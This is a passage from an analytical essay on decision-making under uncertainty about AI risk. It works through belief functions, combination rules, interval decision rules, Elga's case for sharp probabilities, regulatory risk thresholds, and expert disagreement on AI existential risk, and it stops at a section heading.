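Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. He first supposes that each is certain about the rest, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the entries gives three totals:

- Both experts support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

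Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other totals by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief and plausibility are both 0.042 under Dempster's rule, but 0.03 and 0.32 under Yager's.

The result also depends on what the experts meant by 15% and 20%. If they are ignorant about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the original certainties by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance.

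| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

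These differences can reverse a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and a safeguard that removed the risk would cost $200 million. If the remainder means ignorance, expected harm is at least $320 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. If it means certainty, Dempster's rule gives an expected harm of $42 million, so the safeguard is not worth buying, while Yager's rule gives a range of $30 million to $320 million, which does not settle the decision because the safeguard's cost falls within it.

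Dempster's rule gives 0.042, lower than either expert's probability, because it treats both experts as having independent evidence against a catastrophe. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure if both started from a 50% chance and moved down to 15% and 20%. If they had started from 1% and moved up to 15% and 20% on independent evidence, the combined probability would be about 81%. Few analysts would choose the 50% starting point implicit in Dempster's rule for a disaster that has never happened.

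Lohn intends both rules only for independent evidence. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, he suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a weighted geometric mean of the experts' values for each entry and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pooling the triplets of the two experts who are 30% reliable gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which is between their separate assessments.

### From a triplet to expected harm

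Expected harm requires a probability, and the brief calculates one as

p = C / (C + N)

For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 0.001/0.004 = 0.25, even though 99.6% of the triplet is ignorance. Two other treatments are possible. Splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499. Leaving it open gives a range from the belief, 0.001, to the plausibility, 0.997. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, and that a safeguard would remove the risk for $300 million:

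| Treatment of ignorance | Probability | Expected harm, in millions of dollars | Decision at $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the formula | 0.25 | 250 | Do not buy |
| Split it equally | 0.499 | 499 | Buy |
| Leave it open | 0.001 to 0.997 | 1 to 997 | Undecided |

The triplet is the same in every row, so the decision depends only on how the company treats ignorance. The brief's formula is also unstable when ignorance is high. If the triplet changed to [0.002, 0.002, 0.996], belief and plausibility would each rise by only 0.001, but the formula's probability would double to 0.5.

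Lohn adds that, from a Bayesian perspective, ignorance is effectively a 50% prior. But the formula conflicts with Dempster's rule, one of the brief's own methods, which gives about 0.5 rather than 0.25 when an analyst combines the original triplet with a 50% prior.

A decision-maker can still learn from a triplet how much further research might change the estimate, which a probability of 0.25 alone doesn't show. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] also gives 0.25, but it implies that the expert would learn nothing from further study. With 99.6% ignorance, research might change the estimate completely, so the company could reasonably investigate before spending $300 million.

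### The limits of belief functions

Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility don't always bound a probability, particularly after an analyst combines conflicting evidence. He also calls it an important shortcoming that different combination rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes", some of them paradoxical. Suppose one investigator is 99% certain that an attack caused an outage and 1% certain that a hardware fault did, while another is 99% certain of user error and 1% certain of a hardware fault. Dempster's rule gives a hardware fault a belief of 100%, because it is the only cause both investigators allow. Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.01% and assigns the remaining 99.99% to ignorance.

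Experts may also be no better at estimating belief than probability. Lohn thinks they could be worse, because they have had less practice, or better, if the reliability of a source is easier to judge than the truth of its claims. He says the main reason to use these methods is to understand and communicate risk better, rather than to be more accurate. That is reasonable, but a company that has to compare expected harm with a price needs more than clearer communication.

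The brief quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic, as agreeing that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The quotation comes from the abstract of Pearl (1990), *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. In the next sentence, however, Pearl objects that the available methods for turning this evidence into a basis for decisions can't use that richness. He concludes that beliefs updated by these methods can't support rational decisions.

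Pearl interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim. But an engineer deciding whether to replace a part usually wants to know the probability that it is faulty, which can be high even when the evidence doesn't prove it.

In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter tosses a fair coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50% whichever sandwich Mary made, but his belief in winning is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, his belief rises to 50% either way. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay for information that can't change their chance of winning.

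A credal set avoids this mistake. Whatever the probability that the sandwich is ham, Paul's chance of winning is 50%, so the lower and upper expectations of his prize are both $500. Belief functions give a range from $0 to $1,000. Pearl shows that they can't represent a coin with known odds combined with complete ignorance about the sandwich.

Dempster's rule can also make a range too narrow. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is guilty, the jailer had to name prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty can therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, even though nobody has learned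 how the jailer would choose.

Pearl finds a similar problem with if-then rules, which risk models often use. Suppose an expert says that an attack will succeed with certainty 0.9 if the target is old and 0.7 if it is new. One would expect the overall figure to be between 0.7 and 0.9, but a standard way of encoding such rules as belief functions gives 0.63. In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl maintained that belief functions needed extensive experimental and theoretical work before anyone could apply them safely.

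These objections are strongest against the rules for combining and updating beliefs. They don't affect the company's bounds on expected harm, $0.01 million and $82 million, which come directly from its staff's statements about probability. But *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (Strat, 1990) points out that when the information is insufficient, no theory can prescribe an action without a further assumption. If the company knows only these bounds, it still needs a rule for deciding whether to buy the $2 million safeguard.

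## Choosing when expected harm is a range

When the company has only its bounds, the expected value of H could be anywhere from $10,000 to $1 billion, and the $2 million safeguard is worth buying only if that value is above $4 million. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed many rules for such cases. Some rules only eliminate options that the evidence counts against, and here they eliminate neither buying the safeguard nor going without it. Others always pick an option, but here that amounts to treating one point in the range as the expected harm.

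### Rules that only eliminate options

The cautious rules differ in what it takes to reject an option:

- Under interval dominance, the company rejects an option if even its lowest expected loss is higher than another option's highest.
- Under maximality, it rejects an option if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the credal set.
- Under E-admissibility, it keeps an option only if at least one distribution in the set makes that option the best available.

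All three rules leave the company's choice open. The expected loss is [0.01, 1000] without the safeguard and [2.005, 502] with it, and these ranges overlap, so neither option dominates. Maximality compares the two options at the same value of H. The difference, H/2 − 2, ranges from −1.995 to 498, so neither option is always better. E-admissibility also keeps both options, because not buying is best if H is certain to be $1 million, and buying is best if H is certain to be $35 million.

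The rules can disagree in other cases. Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, call dominance between ranges the natural way to order options, but it is the weakest of the three rules. Maximality would reject going without a free safeguard, but dominance would not, because the ranges of expected harm with and without it overlap.

E-admissibility can eliminate options that maximality keeps. Suppose a discount safeguard costs $1.2 million and prevents a quarter of the harm, so the expected loss is 0.75 × H + 1.2. It is better than no safeguard when H is above 4.8 and better than the full safeguard when H is below 3.2. Neither alternative is better at every value of H, so maximality keeps the discount safeguard. But it is never the best of the three, so a company that used E-admissibility would drop it. At H = 4, for example, its expected loss is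 $4.2 million, compared with $4 million for each of the others.

### Rules that always pick an option

To get a decision at $2 million, the company can use a rule that reduces each range of expected losses to one number:

| Rule | Not buying, in millions of dollars | Buying, in millions of dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst expected loss | 1,000 | 502 | Buy |
| Minimise the best expected loss | 0.01 | 2.005 | Do not buy |
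| Minimise the largest regret | 498 | 1.995 | Buy |
| Average the two ends, with 1% of the weight on the worst | 10 | 7 | Buy |

Regret is the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the option that turns out best. If the company does not buy and H is $1,000 million, it loses $1,000 million instead of $502 million, so its regret is $498 million. If it buys and H is only $0.01 million, its regret is $1.995 million.

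The last rule in the table gives a weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to the best. The company should then buy if

1000w + 0.01(1 − w) > 502w + 2.005(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 1.995/499.995, or about 0.4%. Someone who gives the worst case even 1% of the weight will therefore buy the safeguard.

Three of the four rules favour buying, but that is because $2 million is a very low price compared with the top of the range. Other prices show how far apart the rules are:

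| Rule | Value treated as expected harm, in millions of dollars | Buy at prices below |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.01 | $5,000 |
| 1% weight on the worst case | 10 | $5 million |
| Largest regret | 500 | $250 million |
| Worst case | 1,000 | $500 million |

Minimising the largest regret gives the same answer here as using the midpoint, even though it doesn't explicitly assign probabilities. At a price of c million dollars, the safeguard saves a net amount between 0.005 − c and 500 − c million dollars. The company buys if the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible waste, which happens when c is below the midpoint of 0.005 and 500. The earlier objection that midpoints change with the scale therefore applies here too.

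Loui and colleagues discuss another proposal, which they attribute to Starr, to choose the option that the largest share of the allowed distributions favours. To measure that share, the analyst has to spread a neutral weight over the distributions. Buying gets 99.6% of the weight if the company spreads it evenly over the possible means of H, but only 48% if the company spreads it evenly over the powers of ten.

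### Problems with worst cases and regret

The worst-case rule makes the decision depend on the upper end of the estimate, which is usually the part people know least about. If the company raised its estimate of the maximum number of misuse attempts from 100 to 300, the highest acceptable price for the safeguard would rise from $500 million to $1.5 billion, even if nobody had learned anything about the typical attacker.

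The rule is easier to defend when evidence limits the upper expectation. With the earlier caps of 30% on the chance that H exceeds $10 million and 5% on the chance that it exceeds $100 million, the company would pay at most $41 million for the safeguard. That could still be too much, but the limit would no longer depend on treating $1 billion of harm as certain.

Worst cases also give no guidance when they are equally bad for every option. Suppose the company has built an AI tool that finds security flaws. If the tool helps attackers more than defenders, releasing it will cost society $100 billion and withholding it will cost nothing. If it helps defenders more, withholding it will cost $100 billion and releasing it will cost nothing. The worst cases are equal, and so are the largest regrets. If an analyst raised one of the $100 billion estimates to $101 billion, both rules would favour the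 option with the smaller possible loss, even though both estimates are guesses.

A rough probability would be much more useful. If the company thinks there is a 10% to 40% chance that the tool helps attackers more, the expected cost is $10 billion to $40 billion if it releases the tool and $60 billion to $90 billion if it withholds it. These ranges do not overlap, so the company should release the tool under any of the rules above.

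Regret has a further problem, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others looks best. Suppose the company's original safeguard costs $260 million. The largest regret is about $260 million from buying it and $240 million from not buying it, so the company doesn't buy it. Now suppose the company could also withdraw the model from the market, which would cost $600 million and prevent all the harm. If H is $1,000 million, keeping the model on the market without the safeguard loses $400 million more than withdrawing it, so the largest regret from that option rises from $240 million to $400 million. The largest regret is still about $260 million from buying the safeguard, and it is about $600 million from withdrawing the model. The company therefore won't withdraw the model, but it will now buy the safeguard.

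### Accepting a narrower range

Loui and colleagues object that rules such as these ignore probability once the first calculation fails to produce a decision. They prefer to keep minimising expected loss but narrow the probability ranges. An analyst would begin with wide ranges that are very unlikely to be wrong, then accept narrower ranges with a higher risk of error, and stop as soon as one option dominates. The analyst would use the narrower ranges only for that decision, then return to the wide ones.

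In their example, a person finds a berry and can eat it or leave it. Eating it is worth 10 if it is good and −30 if it is bad. Leaving it is worth −10 if the person gets hungry later and 0 otherwise. All four berries the person has eaten so far were good, and the person got hungry on three of 14 similar trips.

| Confidence | Chance the berry is good | Chance of hunger | Value of eating | Value of not eating |
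|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.35 to 1 | 0 to 0.55 | about −16 to 10 | −5.5 to 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0 to 10 | −3 to −1.5 |

At 99% confidence the ranges overlap, so the person can't decide. At 75% confidence, eating the berry is better across the whole range. The midpoints of the 99% ranges favour leaving the berry, which is one reason Loui and colleagues distrust midpoints. The standard formula gives wider ranges for the berry than the ones used here, so a real decision would need an even lower confidence level.

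They answer the objection that narrowing a range is arbitrary by pointing out that the original width was arbitrary too. Someone who reports 0.35 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 has already accepted some risk of error to get a useful answer. But the acceptable risk of error depends on the stakes. If a lottery pays 20 to 1, they consider it pointless to rely on a range with a 5% or greater chance of being wrong.

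This limit is very strict for the company because not buying the safeguard saves at most $1.995 million but could cost $498 million, a ratio of about 250 to 1. The company could therefore refuse the safeguard only on the basis of a range with less than about a 0.4% chance of error. Without the limit, the method could lead to a seriously wrong decision. If staff were 95% confident that H was below $3 million, the company would refuse the safeguard based on that range. But the other 5% of the probability could lie at the top of the full range, so the expected value of H could be as high as 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1000 = $52.9 million.

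Buying on the basis of a narrower range is safer. If staff were 90% confident that H was between $5 million and $200 million, its expected value would be at least 0.9 × $5 million = $4.5 million, even if H were almost zero in the remaining cases. The company can't reason this way from its fuzzy estimate, because even the range with only a guaranteed 50% chance of being right runs from $0.6 million to $197 million, which includes $4 million. Loui and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes give no decision.

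### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that the search for a good rule is hopeless because a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities. He starts with a case in which a range seems natural. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence doesn't seem to support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so one might answer "between 10% and 80%".

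Elga then imagines two bets on a single event, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A person must decide on bet A and, immediately afterwards, on bet B. She knows this in advance, her opinion about rain will not change in between, and she cares only about money, with every dollar counting the same. If she accepts both bets, she gains $5 whatever the weather. The argument then runs as follows:

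1. A perfectly rational person in this situation would accept at least one bet, since rejecting both leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, rain or shine.
2. Anyone with a single probability can meet this requirement. She should accept bet A if her probability of rain is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability satisfies at least one of these conditions.
3. If her probability is the range 10% to 80%, bet A has an expected gain between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule, such as E-admissibility, lets her reject either bet. It therefore lets her reject both, which conflicts with step 1.
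4. A strict rule, such as using the midpoint of the range, avoids the conflict. But it would make a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is also too vague for an exact price.
5. So there is no acceptable way to base choices on a range, and perfect rationality requires a single probability.

The company could make the mistake in step 3. Suppose it refuses the safeguard because H might be low. A partner with the same unknown H then offers the company $3 million a year to cover half of the partner's harm, and the company refuses because H might be high. On average, the safeguard saves H/2 − 2 and the partner's offer gains 3 − H/2, so accepting both would gain $1 million whatever H is. A company that treats each decision as optional can give up that million. It can avoid this by considering together all the decisions that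 depend on the same unknown.

### Replies to Elga

Elga supports step 1 the least. He says he has no further argument for it and asks readers to imagine someone who rejects both bets. Isaac Levi, who developed a version of E-admissibility, had already taken the opposite view. He held that a person need not use the same distribution from the set in two separate decisions. On this view, rejecting bet A and then bet B are each permissible, even though the combination looks foolish.

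Another reply keeps step 1 but applies the rule to whole plans. A person who knows that both bets are coming can compare four plans. Accepting both bets beats rejecting both in every case, so even a permissive rule would eliminate the plan of rejecting both. The remaining difficulty is that once she has rejected bet A, rejecting bet B is permissible again, so to avoid rejecting both she has to let her earlier choice constrain her later one.

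The worst-case rule needs no such commitment. In the philosophical literature, the rule is to maximise minimum expected utility. Someone who follows it and plans ahead will reason backwards:

- If she has accepted bet A, rejecting bet B leaves her with an expected loss of $5 at worst, while accepting it guarantees a gain of $5. She will accept.
- If she has rejected bet A, accepting bet B risks an expected loss of $7.50, while rejecting it costs nothing. She will reject.
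- Her choice about bet A is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts both bets.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule against Elga's objection, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the rule escapes his original criticism. He also corrected his claim that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had precise probabilities, because the philosopher Sarah Moss had found a case in which someone who follows the midpoint rule bets as no rational person with precise probabilities would.

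*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues more broadly that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Some readers still accept Elga's conclusion. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses it to dismiss an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that altruists never have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. Given Elga's own concession, the case for sharpness needs more support than the two bets provide.

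Even if Elga's argument is right, it does not determine which probability the company should use. Elga says that two people with the same evidence might rationally have different sharp probabilities. He also notes that his argument is no problem for theories about how imperfectly rational people should choose. A company with limited staff and little data is in that position, so it can report a range without being confused, though it does have to check that its choices are consistent with one another.

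### When new evidence widens a range

Along with this concession, Elga warned that the worst-case rule can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because of dilation, in which new evidence widens a probability range, sometimes whatever the evidence is.

Suppose good records show that half of all new misuse filters have a serious flaw. The company therefore gives its own new filter a 50% chance of being flawed. It can also run an automated test, but nobody knows how accurate the test is. The accuracy, a, is the same for flawed and sound filters and lies somewhere between 10% and 90%. (A test can be right less than half the time if, for example, its designers misunderstood what a flaw looks like.) If the test reports a flaw, Bayes' theorem gives

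P(flaw | test reports a flaw) = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5(1 − a)) = a

The chance of a flaw is then anywhere from 10% to 90%. If the test reports no flaw, the chance is 1 − a, which is also anywhere from 10% to 90%. Either result will therefore replace the company's precise probability with a very wide range.

Now suppose that a flaw would cost $100 million and that rebuilding the filter would cost $60 million and remove any flaw. Before the test, the expected loss from keeping the filter is $50 million, so the company should keep it. After either result, the worst expected loss from keeping it is $90 million, so a company that follows the worst-case rule will rebuild. Knowing this, it should be willing to pay up to $10 million not to see the result.

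A company with a single probability would never pay to avoid a free test, because it could always ignore the result. If it believed, for instance, that the test was 70% accurate on average, it would put the chance of a flaw at 70% after a bad result and 30% after a good one. It would rebuild only after a bad result, at an average cost of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = $45 million, which is $5 million less than without the test.

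Critics can fairly ask why the company doesn't adopt the range of 10% to 90% before the test, since it knows it will end up there. Defenders can answer that the wider range is accurate, because the records cover filters in general and nobody yet knows how to interpret the result for this one. Even if they are right, paying $10 million to avoid the result is a bad decision. The company could decide before the test to ignore the result, or it could find out more about the test first. If engineers showed that the test was at least 70% accurate, the chance of a flaw would be 70% to 90% after a bad result and 10% to 30% after a good one, so either result would settle whether to rebuild.

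### Which number has to fall below a risk threshold

A regulator who sets a limit on risk faces a similar choice. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. If the estimate of that increase is uncertain, the regulator must decide which number to compare with the limit.

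Suppose a regulator caps the company's expected annual harm at $20 million, and the company uses its log-uniform, independent inputs:

| Number compared with the limit | H, in millions of dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.01 | Pass |
| Median | 3.2 | Pass |
| 75th percentile | 13 | Pass |
| Mean | 18.1 | Pass |
| 95th percentile | 87 | Fail |
| Upper bound | 1,000 | Fail |

An upper quantile can be less cautious than the mean. Here the mean is at about the 80th percentile, so a regulator who used the 75th would be more lenient than one who used the mean. The difference can be extreme when disasters are rarer. If there is a 1% chance that H is $10 billion and a 99% chance that it is zero, the 95th percentile is zero and the mean is $100 million. If the risks were independent, a regulator who approved 100 such systems by their 95th percentiles would have a 63% chance of approving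 at least one with an expected harm of $10 billion a year.

The right number depends on what a mistake costs. Koessler and colleagues discuss the trade-off between false negatives, in which a dangerous system passes, and false positives, in which an acceptable one fails. Suppose that a false negative costs k times as much as a false positive, and that q is the probability that H exceeds the limit. Approval has an expected cost of k × q, and refusal has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the regulator should approve if

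q < 1 / (k + 1)

If a false negative is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the regulator should approve only if q is below 5%, so the 95th percentile of H must be below the limit. If it is 99 times as bad, the 99th percentile must be below the limit.

This calculation assumes that every false negative is equally bad, whether H is slightly above the limit or 50 times higher. If a mistake gets worse in proportion to H, the regulator should use the mean to compare expected costs, as the company does with its safeguard. A regulator who wants a guarantee needs the upper bound, but an upper bound on AI risk is rarely more than a guess. Koessler and colleagues also discuss a margin of safety, which a regulator could apply to any of these numbers, for example by requiring a mean of at most $4 million when the real limit is $20 million.

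The regulator doesn't always need a full distribution. The 30% and 5% caps mentioned earlier limit the 95th percentile of H to at most $100 million and the mean to at most $82 million. If the regulator's limit were $100 million, the company would meet it on both measures, even though the upper bound on H is still $1 billion.

### Thresholds in practice

Older industries often use more than one number. Touzet and colleagues describe how nuclear regulators require two kinds of analysis. In the deterministic kind, engineers assume a severe accident, such as a sudden break in the cooling system, together with the worst single failure of a safety system. They must then show that the fuel stays below a fixed temperature. The plant passes or fails without anyone having to estimate a probability. In the probabilistic kind, engineers make best estimates, rather than pessimistic ones, of the likelihood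 and consequences of thousands of possible accidents. Regulators then compare the results with a tolerable level of risk.

Each analysis covers a weakness in the other. The deterministic test is a worst-case rule, but its upper bound isn't arbitrary because regulators define the accidents in advance and include only credible ones. It can miss accidents that regulators didn't list. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that had been difficult to predict with deterministic analysis. Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI, but they acknowledge that developers don't understand their models well enough to give strong deterministic guarantees.

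AI companies have not settled on a comparable approach. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), all developers' safety frameworks set thresholds in advance to indicate when a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note, but someone still has to choose which of the risk model's outputs must stay below the limit.

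The same choice arises when the threshold is a capability and no one estimates harm. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model can solve at least 50% of one type of hacking task, and the model solves nine out of 20. The observed rate of 45% is below the threshold, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 23% to 68%. If the developer had to show that the upper end was below 50%, it could avoid adding safeguards only if the model solved five or fewer of the 20 tasks.

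Under the EU AI Act, the number chosen from a range of expected harm can determine which rules a provider must follow. The Act lets providers of some AI systems in sensitive areas avoid the high-risk category if they judge that their system poses no significant risk. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the official documents, from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. They do not think expected harm alone can explain the Act's categories, which also reflect a system's benefits and the cost of regulating it. In their severity-first approach, a regulator would first assess how severe the harm from a system could be, and spend money on estimating probabilities only if that severity exceeded a certain level.

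The choice of number also affects how much evidence providers collect. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider who reports the observed frequency of harm has reason to gather little data, because an unobserved harm gets a probability of zero. Reporting an upper confidence bound reverses this incentive. If a provider observes no harm in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000, so a provider who wants to show that the risk is low has to test more.

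Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability, since no single interpretation suits every case. Requiring several estimates would make it harder for a provider to hide an unfavourable figure. Before providers run their tests, the regulator would still need to announce which figure has to be below the limit. Otherwise, each provider could argue afterwards for a figure that passes.

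## Whether expert estimates can carry either representation

Regulators will usually rely on experts for most of the numbers behind either an interval or a probability distribution. When data are scarce, experts have to judge both the ends of the interval and the shape of the distribution. They disagree widely about AI risk, and the ranges they give tend to be too narrow. Switching between intervals and distributions doesn't fix either problem.

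### How far apart the experts are

Lohn's example of sceptics at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25% comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people for each group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), and everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

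After eight weeks of reading and debate, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the gap. Participants also didn't expect evidence to close it soon. One of their best test questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

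The size of the disagreement depends on the question. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

Newer figures also show more agreement about smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. These medians don't establish that the earlier gap has closed, because the event is different and medians don't show how widely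 estimates vary.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that people can sensibly assign probabilities to unique events, and that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection concerns governments. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to those who bear the cost, and a number has no authority without a good reason behind it. They consider three possible sources of justification:

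1. Past observations. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. AI-caused extinction has no close precedent.
2. Theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects the size of an impact to its frequency and its effects. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.
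3. Personal judgement. In a large 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The written reasons were mostly speculation rather than quantitative models.

The 2023 study supports the first of these points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Each group had a reference class, but the data did not determine which one was right.

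A good track record could still be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't help with very rare events. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one reports it exactly and the other never reports less than 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the exact forecaster reliably scored better, even under the more sensitive of two common scoring formulas.

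That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters face different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if all those events had true probabilities below 1%. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should also expect about three of them to happen. If none does, the estimates were probably too high, since that result would have had only a 5% chance if they were right. So evaluators can detect overestimates of rare risks if they have enough comparable cases. They don't have enough for AI-caused extinction, so the objection again depends on the missing reference class.

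Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that there could be biases in the other direction but leave them aside, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a reasonable principle for governments, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

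### Replies

Defenders of forecasting answer that a policymaker can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and readers will interpret the word in different ways. A number at least lets people see how a forecaster's view changes as evidence arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they promise to defend this claim later. A reader pointed out in a comment that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it.

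Another commenter asked what the probabilities assume about prevention. If people would certainly deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but this would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. AI forecasts can be misread in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them cited increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. If an estimate is low because the forecaster expects action, a government can't use it as a reason not to act. The government needs one estimate with the policy and another without it, just as the company needs both for its safeguard.

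### Whether intervals escape the objection

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. This is close to asking for dominance over an interval whose lower end is about zero. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

A range can sometimes settle a policy choice despite the disagreement. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding such a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The measure would prevent $120 billion of expected harm at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, and $20 trillion at the concerned group's estimate of 20%. Both groups should support it if it costs $50 billion, but only the concerned group should if it costs $1 trillion.

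But someone has to choose the ends of the range, and the same objections apply to that choice. No past frequency or accepted theory supports a lower end of 0.12% rather than 0.0001%, and at 0.0001% the measure would prevent only $100 million of expected harm. Only an interval from 0 to 100% needs no justification, and it could not justify spending anything on this risk alone.

An interval claims less than a distribution with the same bounds, so it needs less justification. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites philosophers who hold that, when experts disagree, simple averaging may overstate precision and a credal set is a better model. The average of the two groups' final medians is about 10%, which is far from both medians.

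However, an interval that covers every expert depends heavily on who takes part. Suppose 22 forecasts average 10% and none is above 50%. If a 23rd person forecasts 90%, the average rises to about 13.5%, but the top of the range rises from at most 50% to 90%. To decide whether to include that forecast in the range, an analyst needs to know the reasons behind it. The questions CSET recommends about the strength of the evidence for and against a risk can help with this.

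### How often stated ranges contain the truth

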